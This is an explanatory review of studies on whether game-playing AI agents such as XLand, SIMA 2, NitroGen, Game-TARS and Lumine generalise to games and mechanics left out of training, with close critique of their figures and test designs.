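In another test, the target stood on a platform with no ramp leading up to it, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the edge, then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the throwing may just be what the agent does when nothing else works. Such behaviour would still be useful, but it would not require understanding that a slab can serve as a ramp.

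The agent needed well-chosen tasks as well as a large task space. Training used only tasks that the agent had not yet mastered but could do better than a player pressing random keys. Without this filter, a simplified version of the system scored about 65% lower on the measure that tracks the harder games.

### Working out hidden rules from memory

In XLand, objects always behaved in the same way. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) changed that with "production rules", which determine what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent, AdA, has to discover them by experimenting.

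AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts, but AdA keeps its memory and can see when it has earned a reward. Its network weights stay fixed during the test. In training, AdA also had repeated attempts at each of a huge number of tasks, so it was rewarded for experimenting early whenever that earned more reward later. In one held-out task, where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, AdA tried different combinations in its first attempts and later went straight to the right one. With eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a copy trained on the test tasks themselves.

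More attempts raised AdA's score on over 80% of 1,000 held-out generated tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, although the players complained of lag that may have held them back. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training.

This study also measured the effect of variety by comparing agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with agents trained on a pool of 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool had higher test scores, particularly on the tasks where agents did worst, and the larger of two networks gained more from the larger pool. But that pool had 12.5 times as many landscapes and ten times as many games, so it is unclear whether the added landscapes or the added games mattered.

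### More worlds for the same amount of practice

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) varied the number of training cities from 1 to 30 while keeping practice at 200 episodes in total, or about seven per city when there were 30. A coding agent built the city scenes, and a vision-language model had to walk to a given point or object in them. Success in unseen cities rose by 5.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested.

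The model's weights did not change here either. It wrote notes after each episode, condensed them into general advice every ten episodes and reread them later. For example, it advised steering 45 degrees away from the goal's direction in dense areas to avoid the corners of buildings. Using thirty cities probably made the advice less tied to one street plan. Variety therefore probably helped, but by improving the model's written advice rather than a policy learned from scratch.

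The 5.5-point gain is also small, about 18 episodes if the comparison used all 329 of the study's held-out episodes. With that many episodes and this model's success rates of around 25%, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be about 3.4 points, so chance could explain much of the gain.

Adding training environments can even reduce success in new ones. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), agents' success in new environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each environment contributed 256 training samples regardless of the total, so the drop wasn't due to less practice in each one. Success under training conditions also fell, from 66.3% at 40 environments to 42.1% at 160, so the agents seem to have failed to learn the training environments properly rather than memorised them. A more carefully designed mix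 of environments did better with the same number of samples per environment. This fits the experience with XLand and AdA, where choosing tasks of the right difficulty made a large difference.

### What stayed the same in every world

In each of these studies, the test worlds had the same controls as the training worlds. The action that gripped a toothbrush also gripped a pencil, and every XLand game used the same movements and gadgets. The physics also stayed the same, because each set of worlds ran on one engine. An agent could therefore rely completely on each action always working the same way, and training would not have penalised this reliance, however much the goals or landscapes varied.

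AdA is a partial exception, because its production rules are mechanics and many were new to it. But all the rules follow one template, which each rule fills in differently: when objects meet a condition, they disappear and may leave others behind. A tree that falls only if the player holds a button until a ring fills doesn't fit that template. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues more generally that adding tasks inside one world does not usually prepare an agent for worlds with other rules, because such training never rewards adapting to different rules.

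The language was also narrow. XLand and AdA used formulas, and Oh's and Hill's agents received short phrases that followed a fixed pattern. *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025) extended such tests to determiners and prepositions, but used simple shapes such as capsules and prisms.

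## Does training on many games carry over to a game that was left out?

Much of what stays constant in XLand changes when an agent moves from one commercial game to another. The engine, menus and physics all differ, and a key press that opens a chest in one game may throw away the player's sword in the next. In 2024, Abi Raad and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by leaving one environment at a time out of SIMA's training.

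### The SIMA experiment

The recordings came from more than ten environments. Players explored randomly generated planets in No Man's Sky, built factories in Satisfactory, and planned heists in Teardown, where they could smash through walls. The research environments included the Playhouse and the new Construction Lab, where agents build ramps and bridges from blocks. Many instructions recur across these environments, because people ask to turn left or walk to a landmark in almost any 3D game.

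SIMA processes screen images with two pretrained encoders. SPARC was trained to match details of pictures with words, and Phenaki was trained to predict how a video continues. The researchers trained both further on footage from some of their environments. Networks trained from scratch combine the encoders' output with the instruction and a memory of earlier moments, and the policy outputs eight actions at a time. Classifier-free guidance increases the instruction's influence on those actions.

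The researchers compared agents that shared this design but had trained on different games. For each test environment, they trained a specialist on that environment alone. They also trained a single all-games agent on every environment except Hydroneer and Wobbly Life, two games set aside for informal tests. Finally, for each test environment, they trained a left-out agent in the same way as the all-games agent but without that environment. The tests covered 1,485 tasks in seven environments, three of them built for research.

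On average, the all-games agent scored 67% higher than the specialists. It beat the specialist in all seven environments, and every difference was statistically significant (the largest p-value was 0.036). But this agent had trained on the test environments too, so the result shows that recordings from other games improve play in a familiar game, not that they prepare an agent for an unseen one.

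The figure is also an average of ratios, so a game with a weak specialist counts heavily. A rise from 10% to 25% is a gain of 150%, while a rise from 50% to 60% is a gain of only 20%. On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, the all-games agent succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players.

Agents tested on a game left out of their training could follow instructions such as "go down the hill", and they sometimes grabbed an object of a named colour. Red looks the same in every game, and most games use the left mouse button to grab things or interact with them. In nearly every environment, these agents beat an agent that received no instructions, and in some they matched or beat the specialist. They did less well on interactions specific to the left-out game.

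An agent trained without the left-out game could match the specialist trained only on that game without having worked out anything new about it. Recordings of a single game probably contain fewer examples of common skills, such as moving around, so the agent trained on many games could match the specialist by being better at those skills.

In some of these tests, the encoders had been trained on the left-out game's graphics, which may have helped the agent a lot. When Abi Raad and colleagues replaced the encoders with an image network trained from scratch, the all-games agent did clearly worse overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in three of the seven environments.

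The left-out agent did about as well on Goat Simulator 3 as the specialist, even though the encoders had not seen the game, so something besides familiar graphics must have carried over. However, the specialist was probably weak, because the researchers had few recordings of the game. To limit overfitting, they used the specialist's best checkpoint, which came after 400,000 training steps instead of the usual 1.2 million. Choosing the best checkpoint favours the specialist but can't make up for missing data. The WorldLab specialist was also at a disadvantage, because some of its recordings came from older versions of the environment that behaved differently.

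The researchers trained the all-games agent from three random seeds but each comparison agent from only one. Two runs of the same training can produce noticeably different agents, and the error bars on the left-out agents' scores reflect variation between tasks, not between runs. The broad pattern, in which shared skills transfer and game-specific ones don't, is fairly safe because it recurs across environments. It is much less certain whether the left-out agent or the specialist is better in any one game.

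### Practising the new game first

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained on far more games, using online videos that show a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen, with buttons that light up as the player presses them. Software finds the gamepad and reads the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. It then masks the picture so that a policy can't learn to copy the button presses from it. After filtering, the dataset contained 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games.

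NitroGen predicts the next 16 gamepad actions from a single frame. It can't take instructions, so the researchers chose test tasks whose opening view makes the goal clear, such as a boss fight. The results therefore measure skill at acting in a game but don't show whether an agent would follow instructions there.

According to the paper's summary, NitroGen transfers to unseen games, with success rates up to 52% higher than those of models trained from scratch. In the experiment behind this figure, the researchers held one game out of pretraining, then trained the model further on 30 hours of recorded play from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings. The 52% therefore measures how much better a model learns a new game if it has already learned many others, not its zero-shot performance.

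The 52% is also relative and applies only to combat. If the model trained from scratch won 40% of its fights, this gain would raise that to about 61%. In the same game, a 3D action role-playing game, the gain was 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks that depend on the game's own mechanics. So even with 30 hours of practice in the new game, training on other games hardly helped with the mechanics specific to it. SIMA showed the same pattern with a different design and very different data.

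The benefit of pretraining also seems to depend on how typical the new game is. Averaged over different amounts of practice data, pretraining improved success by 25% in the action role-playing game and by 10% in a roguelike, a game with randomly generated levels. The player sees this roguelike from above at an angle. Action role-playing games make up 34.9% of the training hours, more than any other genre. Magne and colleagues think pretraining helped less in the roguelike because its look and mechanics are rarer in the training data, but two games are too few to confirm this.

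Without further training, NitroGen also completed some of the 30 tasks tested in ten games, with successes across a range of genres. But these games were not held out of training, and the model may have seen parts of the fixed levels. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time, which is evidence that it can handle new layouts under familiar rules.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, found clearer transfer on an easier problem. They recorded people playing 31 games and trained a model to watch video of play and work out the player's key presses and mouse movements. In games it had never seen, this model was much more accurate than models trained on a single game, and it could adjust to a new mouse sensitivity as it watched. The visible effects of these inputs must therefore have a lot in common across games. The problem is easier because the model sees what happened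 after each input. If the view swings to the right, the player probably moved the mouse to the right. A policy has to decide whether to look right before the view moves.

### From Minecraft to a close relative

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a proper zero-shot test in *GameWAM*. They trained a model on Minecraft to predict the next frames as well as the next actions, so that it would learn how the world changes as the player acts. They then tested the model without further training in VoxeLibre, another game about mining and building in a world of blocks. The model received short instructions such as "Chop down the oak log" and had 20 attempts at each of six tasks.

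The agent succeeded in 71 of the 120 attempts. It chopped the tree 17 times out of 20, placed a block 16 times, mined stone 14 times, killed a zombie 12 times, mined iron ore 10 times and killed the cow only twice. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 64% to 95% for the tree and from about 3% to 30% for the cow. They don't overlap, so the difference between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

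The agent's difficulty with the cow in VoxeLibre is puzzling because it can chase animals in Minecraft, the game it was trained on. Guo and colleagues show it hunting a horse there, which takes many hits while the animal keeps moving. VoxeLibre's cow may look too different from Minecraft's, or it may move differently when attacked. We can't determine which from the success count alone.

The two games share most of their conventions, and Guo and colleagues kept some of the remaining differences out of the test. They wrote a fixed mapping between VoxeLibre's controls and the ones the agent had learned, so the agent didn't have to adapt to any change in the key bindings (the $b_c$ of the earlier equation). They also left out every task that uses a menu, because the two games' menus differ substantially. The remaining tasks used basic actions that work in much the same way in both games. Guo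 and colleagues acknowledge this and present the test as a diagnostic, without claiming broad transfer.

It would help to know how the same agent does on these six tasks in Minecraft. A 50% success rate on iron ore could mean that the agent lost half of its ability when it changed games, or that it lost none and succeeds only half the time in Minecraft too.

### Rules and controls in the prompt

Game-TARS was trained much more broadly, on over 20,000 hours of play across about 500 games. One of its experiments supports SIMA's result about familiar games. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games to the training raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. The amount of training data also grew, so the number of games may not explain the whole gain. Adding image captions, questions about pictures and recordings of agents doing other computer work then raised success to 72%, which suggests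 that games aren't the only useful source of training data.

*Game-TARS* reports tests on four 3D browser games that the agent had not trained on (a race, a jumping game, the endless runner Temple Run and a flying game). In the jumping and flying games, the agent beat people who were new to them. However, the prompt stated the basic rules and listed the controls, and the game paused whenever the model needed time to compute.

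The researchers also counted the best of at least five runs, which raises scores a lot when performance varies. A player who clears a level in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of clearing it at least once in five independent attempts. The researchers reported the human players' best scores too, so the comparison may still be fair. But it compares good runs, and a user who gives the agent one instruction would see its typical run.

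In ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, Game-TARS outscored GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all of the four maps. It peeked around corners and dodged projectiles. The other models have extensive textual knowledge of Doom, so their lower scores are good evidence that training on games teaches something useful in an unseen one. However, Game-TARS's training data included shooting games, and aiming at an approaching monster takes much the same skill in most shooters.

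Training on many games can also make an agent worse at a new one. *Game-TARS* describes an agent that may press the space bar when told to jump with the up arrow, because the space bar was the jump key in many of its training recordings. It may also keep pressing W, the most common key in the data, regardless of what is on the screen.

To fix this, the researchers scrambled the keys during the later part of training. In one recording, they might replace every W with an X and state in the prompt that X means "move forward". An agent that had only memorised W would then fail, so training rewarded reading the list of controls. They also multiplied all mouse movements in a stretch of recording by a random factor, so the agent had to work out the sensitivity from how far the view turned after its earlier movements.

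This addresses a weakness in the studies of the small simulated worlds, where an action always had the same effect during training, but it covers only the key bindings. "Move forward" still means moving forward, and somebody has to write the list of controls for each new game. A new player without such a list would have to look at the screen or experiment.

### One game, then three others

Lumine trained on only one game, Genshin Impact. Its recordings came mostly from a single region of the game, and it also trained on 15 hours of play with written reasoning. The researchers then ran it in three other games without further training or changes to the prompt.

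Lumine first faced an easier test, in a region of Genshin Impact that its training data left out. The controls and menus were familiar, but the map, enemies and story were new. For the first hour, it played about as efficiently as in the region it was trained on. A later failure came from a familiar menu and was unrelated to the new region. Lumine switched off quest tracking by mistake, and when it tried to switch it back on, it moved the mouse while clicking, which counted as a drag. It treated the attempt as successful, closed the menu and wandered around for about two hours.

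Of the three new games, Wuthering Waves is the most like Genshin Impact. Both are open-world action games with similar controls and combat rhythm. Lumine finished the first two main missions in 107 minutes, while first-time players took 101 on average. The game came out after the knowledge cutoff of Lumine's base model, so the model's training data is unlikely to include anything about it.

The times are only a rough measure of skill because the human averages come from five experienced gamers, some of whom skipped the dialogue while others read it all or stopped to collect treasure. Lumine also had a very general instruction, to complete the main storyline, and the game's quest markers and hints led it from place to place. Unlike the SIMA tests, which used specific instructions, a run through the story can't show whether Lumine would carry out a user's specific request in a new game.

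The agent's mistakes in Wuthering Waves show how much it treated the game as Genshin Impact. *Lumine* reports that the agent called the monsters Hilichurls, the name of a kind of monster in Genshin Impact. It also sometimes misread the on-screen prompt for F, the interact key, as E, and used a combat skill instead. Because the two games are so similar, habits from Genshin Impact mostly work, and the agent can progress quickly without learning new rules.

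Honkai: Star Rail is a better test, because some of those habits are wrong there. Characters take turns in combat, nobody can jump, and the combat keys have other meanings:

| Input | Genshin Impact | Honkai: Star Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attack | Mouse click | Q |
| E | Uses a skill at once | Uses a skill, which may need a target |
| Q | Elemental Burst, a special attack | Normal attack |
| 1 to 4 | Switch between characters | Each character's ultimate ability, confirmed with the space bar |

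Lumine completed the first chapter and reached the second in 7 hours, compared with 4.7 for new human players. The details of its play suggest that it did not adapt well to turn-based combat. It had not learned that it had to choose a target or press the space bar to confirm. E, Q and the number keys matter in both games, so pressing them as it had in the training game sometimes produced a valid move, which kept the fights going. The final boss defeated Lumine's whole team several times. Lumine then lowered the difficulty setting and barely won.

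Movement caused similar trouble. When a quest marker lay across a gap, Lumine tried to jump, as it would in Genshin Impact, and ran into an invisible wall. It sometimes took another route, but more often it returned to the same spot, because the marker was still there and its memory of recent frames covers only about four seconds. It eventually got through, more likely because it kept trying than because it understood that this game has no jump.

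In Black Myth: Wukong, an action game with realistic graphics, Lumine could walk and fight a little but couldn't complete longer tasks. The game hides the health bar and other indicators while the player explores. Lumine mistook the screen without indicators for a cutscene and stopped pressing keys to wait for it to end. It also had trouble recognising the health bar when it was visible, and hadn't learned how to restore health. The failure was probably due partly to these unfamiliar conventions and partly to Wukong's fights, which are much less forgiving than those in the other games.

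## What does building the agent on a pretrained model add in unseen games?

The first SIMA agent (SIMA 1) learned English only from game recordings, so it could not interpret words that never appeared in them. Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 on its pretrained Gemini model and tested both agents on the same tasks in two games that neither had trained on. SIMA 2 also had other kinds of extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained model. But it is probably the most direct evidence so far of what a pretrained model adds in an unfamiliar game.

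### How DeepMind turned Gemini into SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* uses Gemini Flash-Lite as its base model instead of the generally more capable Gemini Pro because the agent has to respond quickly enough to play in real time.

The first stage of training was behavioural cloning on recordings of play from three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The researchers cut most of the recordings into short spans, each with one instruction and the matching frames and key presses. A long session in Valheim might yield hundreds of spans, such as one for picking up a stone and another for opening the inventory. Gemini models wrote extra labels for some of the recordings.

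Training a language model only on key presses tends to erase what it knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. An agent that had forgotten what a tomato looks like would gain little from being built on Gemini. The researchers therefore mixed data from Gemini's pretraining with the gameplay, and they found this crucial for keeping the model's vision, dialogue and reasoning. The table shows how much the model's scores on three tests unrelated to games changed, relative to the same Gemini model without the game training.

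| Test | After learning from recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Maths (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The agent kept most of Gemini's ability on all three tests. The researchers call the losses modest, but losing a quarter of the maths score seems more than modest. None of the tests measures the knowledge that matters most in a game, such as what a campfire looks like or what a pickaxe is for.

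Recordings of play don't include the players' thoughts. To connect thoughts with actions, the researchers made what they call bridge data. They picked a fairly small number of good recordings in which a player carried out an instruction, and Gemini Pro added thoughts and remarks to each one. These had to fit what the player could see at that moment and what the player did next. Some examples show a player correcting a mistake, following several instructions in a row or using something seen earlier. Others include moments when the player should do nothing, so that the agent learns to stand still once it has finished.

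The last training stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic success checks. The researchers collected tasks by putting people into random game states and asking them to suggest things to do. They also ran the success checks over old recordings to find moments when a player had achieved something, and paired each moment with a nearby saved state. They removed tasks that people couldn't finish within the time limit. The agent also earned rewards for correctly answering questions about what was on the screen. All of this took place in the training games.

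### From a ripe tomato to a red house

One user told SIMA 2 to "go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", an instruction of a kind the recordings are unlikely to contain. Before moving, the agent wrote to itself that the description matched the red house down the street on the right. It then told the user where it was going and walked there.

The note splits the problem into two easier ones. If $o$ stands for the recent frames, $\ell$ for the instruction, $r$ for the written reasoning and $a$ for the actions, then

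$$\pi(r, a \mid o, \ell) = \pi(r \mid o, \ell)\;\pi(a \mid o, \ell, r)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing a particular note. Writing a good one requires knowing that ripe tomatoes are red and spotting a red house in the picture, and Gemini could do both before it played a game. The second factor is the probability of the key presses once the note is in the context. By then the task is to walk to a red house, and the recordings contain many examples of walking to things. Pretraining therefore only has to turn an unfamiliar request into a familiar one, because the recordings teach the agent how to move.

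SIMA 2 could also recognise a familiar object in unfamiliar graphics. In ASKA, one of the two unseen games, the researchers asked both agents to find a campfire. SIMA 1 had seen campfires in its training games but struggled to apply the concept to ASKA's graphics. SIMA 2 looked around, reported a possible campfire in the distance, walked over and said it had found one.

It is less certain that the written note causes the behaviour. In the bridge data, Gemini Pro wrote the notes after the player had acted, so the agent learned from notes that matched the actions but did not cause them. Training still favours using the notes, since a sentence about a red house makes the next key presses easier to predict. But the network might connect "ripe tomato" with the red house without writing anything down. Researchers could check this by changing "red" to "blue" in the agent's note and watching which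 house it walks to. The SIMA 2 paper reports no such test.

SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, which is firmer evidence that something carries over from pretraining. All of its training in how to act used English, so its understanding of instructions in these other languages must come from Gemini. The agent also accepts drawings. When a user sketched a tree and asked it to find that kind of object and interact with it appropriately, it found a tree and chopped it down.

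However, these examples involve new instructions. An agent can understand a request in any language without knowing which button swings an axe in a game it has never played.

### Two games left out of training

In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village and gives its inhabitants jobs such as farming and gathering wood. The researchers chose this game because Gemini had probably learned little about it. They chose Minecraft because Gemini had already learned what its creatures look like and what its materials are called, and they tested whether the agent could use this knowledge to complete tasks it had never practised.

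ASKA is new to the agent, but the researchers note that it needs many of the same broad skills as the training games, such as gathering resources, crafting and fighting. One of those training games, Valheim, is also a survival game about Vikings. The menus, graphics and many of the rules differ, but an agent that has learned to gather wood in Valheim has a good idea of how to get it from trees in ASKA.

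For Minecraft, the researchers took 50 tasks from MineDojo, a set of challenges with automatic success checks. The tasks involve fighting, harvesting and working through the game's sequence of tools. Each has 15 starting worlds.

In ASKA, SIMA 1 generally managed only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, it completed two of the 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26 types at least some of the time, including collecting coal, cobblestone and logs, and fighting zombies, skeletons and spiders.

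A type of task counts as completed if SIMA 2 succeeded at it just once across 15 worlds, so completing 26 types doesn't mean it succeeded about half the time. The paper shows the success rates in a chart, but its text gives only the improvement over SIMA 1, which is "over 10%" in each game. This must mean percentage points, since a 10% relative improvement on SIMA 1's tiny Minecraft score would be almost nothing.

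The counts also set limits on the Minecraft scores. If every type of task has equal weight, the overall success rate is the average

$$J = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the success rate on task type $k$. For SIMA 1, only two of the $p_k$ are above zero, so its score can't exceed 2/50, or 4%. SIMA 2's score can't exceed 26/50, or 52%, and it must be above 10% because it beat SIMA 1 by more than that. Press coverage has given much higher numbers. In The Decoder's *Deepmind’s latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*, SIMA 1 completes 15% to 30% of tasks in the two games and SIMA 2 completes 45% to 75%. SIMA 1's figure can't be right for Minecraft, and neither can the upper end of SIMA 2's.

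SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. These rates come from the training games, according to the caption in DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2*, so they don't measure performance in unseen games. They show that SIMA 2 is nearly as good as experienced players at short tasks in games it was trained on.

The difference between SIMA 2's Minecraft score and 65% reflects differences in the tasks as well as any failure to generalise. In the training games, SIMA 2 came close to people at interacting with things and handling objects, but did less well at gathering resources and at combat. Most of the Minecraft tasks test those two weaker skills. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player typically has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, or else chase the animal. An agent that is bad at this in Valheim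 will probably be bad at something similar in Minecraft, whether or not the rules there confuse it.

The success checks may also have widened the difference between the two agents. The stricter rules in the newer tests favour an agent that stands still once it has finished. SIMA 2 had practised this, whereas SIMA 1 came before these rules. In ASKA, where the checks rely on the screen and the agent's actions, part of SIMA 2's lead could therefore come from stopping when it had finished. This is less of a concern in Minecraft, where the checks use the game's internal state.

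### How people did on their first try

To see whether these low scores reflect the agent's limits or tasks that are hard for anyone new to the game, the researchers recruited people who had played video games but never Minecraft or ASKA. The researchers counted only first attempts, because after two or three tasks people know the basic mechanics and the layout of the world. People succeeded on roughly 19% of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks.

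Both figures are far below the 71% that experienced players achieved in the training games. The players and tasks were different, so the comparison is imprecise, but it does show that most people also fail in an unfamiliar game when they have one try and little time.

The researchers conclude that the agent is approaching the level of a person meeting these games for the first time, and they warn against reading too much into the comparison. The conditions differed in several ways:

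| | People | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft tasks | 16 | 50 |
| ASKA tasks | 25 | The whole ASKA test set |
| Earlier knowledge of the game | Had never played it | Had never played it, but Gemini may have learned about it from text and pictures |
| Written help | A guide to the core mechanics and controls | The instruction, and possibly more |
| Typical reason for failure | Ran out of time | Explored badly |

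The researchers describe the smaller sets of tasks as representative, but they don't give the agent's score on those tasks. The human figures are also imprecise. They match 3 successes out of 16 in Minecraft and 8 out of 25 in ASKA, which would fit one attempt per task, but the researchers don't state the number of attempts. If so, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 43% in Minecraft and from 17% to 52% in ASKA. Agents scoring 15% and 40% would then both be compatible with human performance in Minecraft.

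"Approaching" suggests that the agent scored somewhat lower than the people. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 would then have scored between 10% and 19%. On the 26 types of task it could do at all, its success rate would be between about 19% and 37%, so it would have failed even these more often than not. The ASKA results seem to be in a similar range, since SIMA 2 passed less than a quarter of another set of ASKA tasks before it had practised there.

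The written help could matter a lot. The paper describes the agent's prompt as including the current instruction but doesn't specify, even in its appendices, whether the prompt also lists a game's controls. If it doesn't, SIMA 2 had to rely on habits from other games, on-screen text or whatever Gemini had learned about the keys, so the human players had an advantage. If it does, the comparison was more even, but the test was easier than it looks because the agent didn't have to work out the controls.

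People and the agent had the same time limits, but the limits probably hurt people more. In the training games, people scored higher when they had no time limit, and substantially higher in combat. It is less clear that extra time would help an agent that searches in the wrong places. SIMA 2 has a short memory because a long context would slow its responses. This may be one reason it explores badly, since it may search the same place again after forgetting it has been there.

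Counting only first attempts is fair for measuring zero-shot performance, since the agent's weights don't change during the test either. But it leaves out how well people learn with practice. After ten minutes in ASKA, a person would probably do far better than 32%, while SIMA 2 would still have the same weights and only a few recent frames and notes to learn from.

### Photorealistic worlds

ASKA and Minecraft are video games, like most of the agent's training environments. To test SIMA 2 in a less familiar setting, the researchers tried it in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive 3D scene from a description or a picture. A user moves through the scene with a keyboard and mouse, and the model produces each new view as they go. The researchers generated photorealistic city streets and natural landscapes and asked the agent to go to particular places, which it could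 do across a wide range of scenes.

Contamination is hardly a problem here, since the scenes didn't exist before the test. The experiment was qualitative, though. The researchers describe the agent as performing well, particularly at navigation, but give no success rate for this first try and no comparison with SIMA 1. DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* speaks of "an unprecedented level of adaptability", which is a strong claim to base on a test without a score.

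The worlds were also new only in look and layout. The agent mostly had to walk somewhere, and walking works much as it does in any game. A photorealistic street may even be easier for an agent built on Gemini than Minecraft's blocks. The agent never practised in such a street, but Gemini's pretraining presumably included a huge number of photographs of real ones. So the result is encouraging evidence that skills learned in games can be combined with a pretrained model's ability to recognise real-looking things, but it provides almost no evidence about unfamiliar mechanics.

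That may change as generated worlds improve. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 whose more advanced physics might allow tests that require an agent to do more than walk.

The SIMA 2 researchers see the Genie 3 experiment as a first step towards robots. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, who was open-minded about this but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". He also described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode" and noted that earlier attempts to train one system for many games had not succeeded.

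### Which part of the change helped?

DeepMind's announcement attributes the better generalisation to Gemini. Unlike SIMA 1, SIMA 2 has Gemini's knowledge and can reason in writing. But its training also added a new game (Space Engineers), labels and bridge data that Gemini wrote, and a stage of reinforcement learning. Any of these changes might have raised its scores in ASKA and Minecraft.

The case for world knowledge is strongest in Minecraft. Someone who has never heard of the game might not recognise a grey cube with black specks as coal, or guess that mining it takes a pickaxe. The researchers suspect that SIMA 1 failed partly for reasons like this and partly because the game looks abstract. The increase from two types of task to 26 fits that explanation well. If Gemini had learned little about ASKA, knowledge of that game can't explain much, but general knowledge still could. For example,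 SIMA 1's difficulty in finding the campfire was in recognising one drawn in another style, rather than in planning or acting quickly enough.

Knowledge isn't enough by itself, though. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's own training games.

A bigger improvement in Minecraft than in ASKA isn't enough to establish how much knowing about the game contributed. The two games also have different tasks and success checks, and ASKA is closely related to one of the training games.

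The evidence for written reasoning consists of examples like the red house. The researchers also built a combined system in which the slower Gemini Pro watches the recent video, gives SIMA 2 one instruction at a time and keeps a written summary as its memory. With this help, the agent built a campfire from a diagram of the steps, followed a user's request to do the opposite of every later instruction, and played a guessing game in which it had to explore to find out which object the user had in mind. This system would be well suited to a proper test because SIMA 2 itself stays the same, so any improvement would have to come from the added reasoning and memory. But the researchers present these as demonstrations, without success rates or a comparison with SIMA 2 alone, and they don't run the combined system on the ASKA and Minecraft tests.

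Some of SIMA 2's improvement in ASKA is probably general competence from more training, which an agent without Gemini might also have gained. Reinforcement learning may teach an agent to aim more precisely, click through menus faster and stop when it has finished, and these skills are useful in a game it has never seen. SIMA 2 did about twice as well as SIMA 1 in the training games, and experiments with SIMA 1 had already shown that common skills such as moving around carry over to new games.

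No published comparison separates these explanations. A full experiment would train eight agents on the same recordings, one for each combination of having or lacking a pretrained base, written reasoning and reinforcement learning. That would be expensive, but two parts of it would be much cheaper. The researchers could take the version of SIMA 2 from before reinforcement learning, which they already gave the maths and coding tests, and run it in ASKA and Minecraft. They could also stop the finished agent from writing out its reasoning and see how far its scores fall. Neither test would show how much the pretrained base contributes, but together they would show how much of the improvement is left after accounting for written reasoning and reinforcement learning.

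Another approach is to use a game whose rules change after the model's pretraining ends, so that the model can't have learned the new rules from the internet. An old guide to such a game could mislead an agent as easily as help it. DeepMind may soon have such a game in EVE Frontier, an online space game that players can partly reprogram. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes plans for research in it and still presents SIMA 2 as the company's general game agent.

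## How does an agent use on-screen cues to work an unfamiliar mechanic?

SIMA 2's scores in ASKA and Minecraft average over tasks ranging from opening a map to fighting zombies, so they are of little use for judging how the agent handles a single unfamiliar mechanic. The clearest example comes from The Gunk, a game about cleaning up an alien planet, which SIMA 2 also did not train on. The player removes black and red gunk with a suction tool unlike anything in the training games, and wildlife returns to an area once the gunk is gone.

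### Clearing gunk, step by step

A person gave SIMA 2 one instruction at a time, and the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, up to a checkpoint called Campsite. It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared gunk from two areas. According to *SIMA 2*, the agent used the on-screen words ABSORB and HOLD to work out that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

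To use an on-screen cue, the agent has to notice it, read it, connect it with an object and a control, hold the button down long enough, and check that the gunk is disappearing.

The agent may miss the cue because the text takes up little of the screen and The Gunk is a dark game. Many games also show a prompt only when the character is close to the right object, so an agent that stops too far away never sees it.

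SIMA 2 can evidently read text in a game. When a user in No Man's Sky asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, the agent walked up to one, read the text that appeared and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. But if the agent misreads even one letter in a key prompt, it will press the wrong key and can fail the task.

The words ABSORB and HOLD are hard to connect with an object and a control. "Hold" can mean keeping a button down or carrying something, and neither word names a button. The agent must have inferred the left mouse button from an icon beside the words or from something it already knew, such as the convention that this button operates whatever tool the character is carrying.

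An agent must be able to control how long it holds the button. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cradle* that few earlier agents could do this, although players of the western Red Dead Redemption 2 must hold a key down to open the weapon menu. A test's rules can also prevent long holds. *PlaySuite* (2026), a large set of games for testing models, limits each hold to two seconds and tells the model never to repeat an action more than twice without clear progress. A model that obeyed these rules probably couldn't use a tool that must be held for five unbroken seconds, even if it understood the cue.

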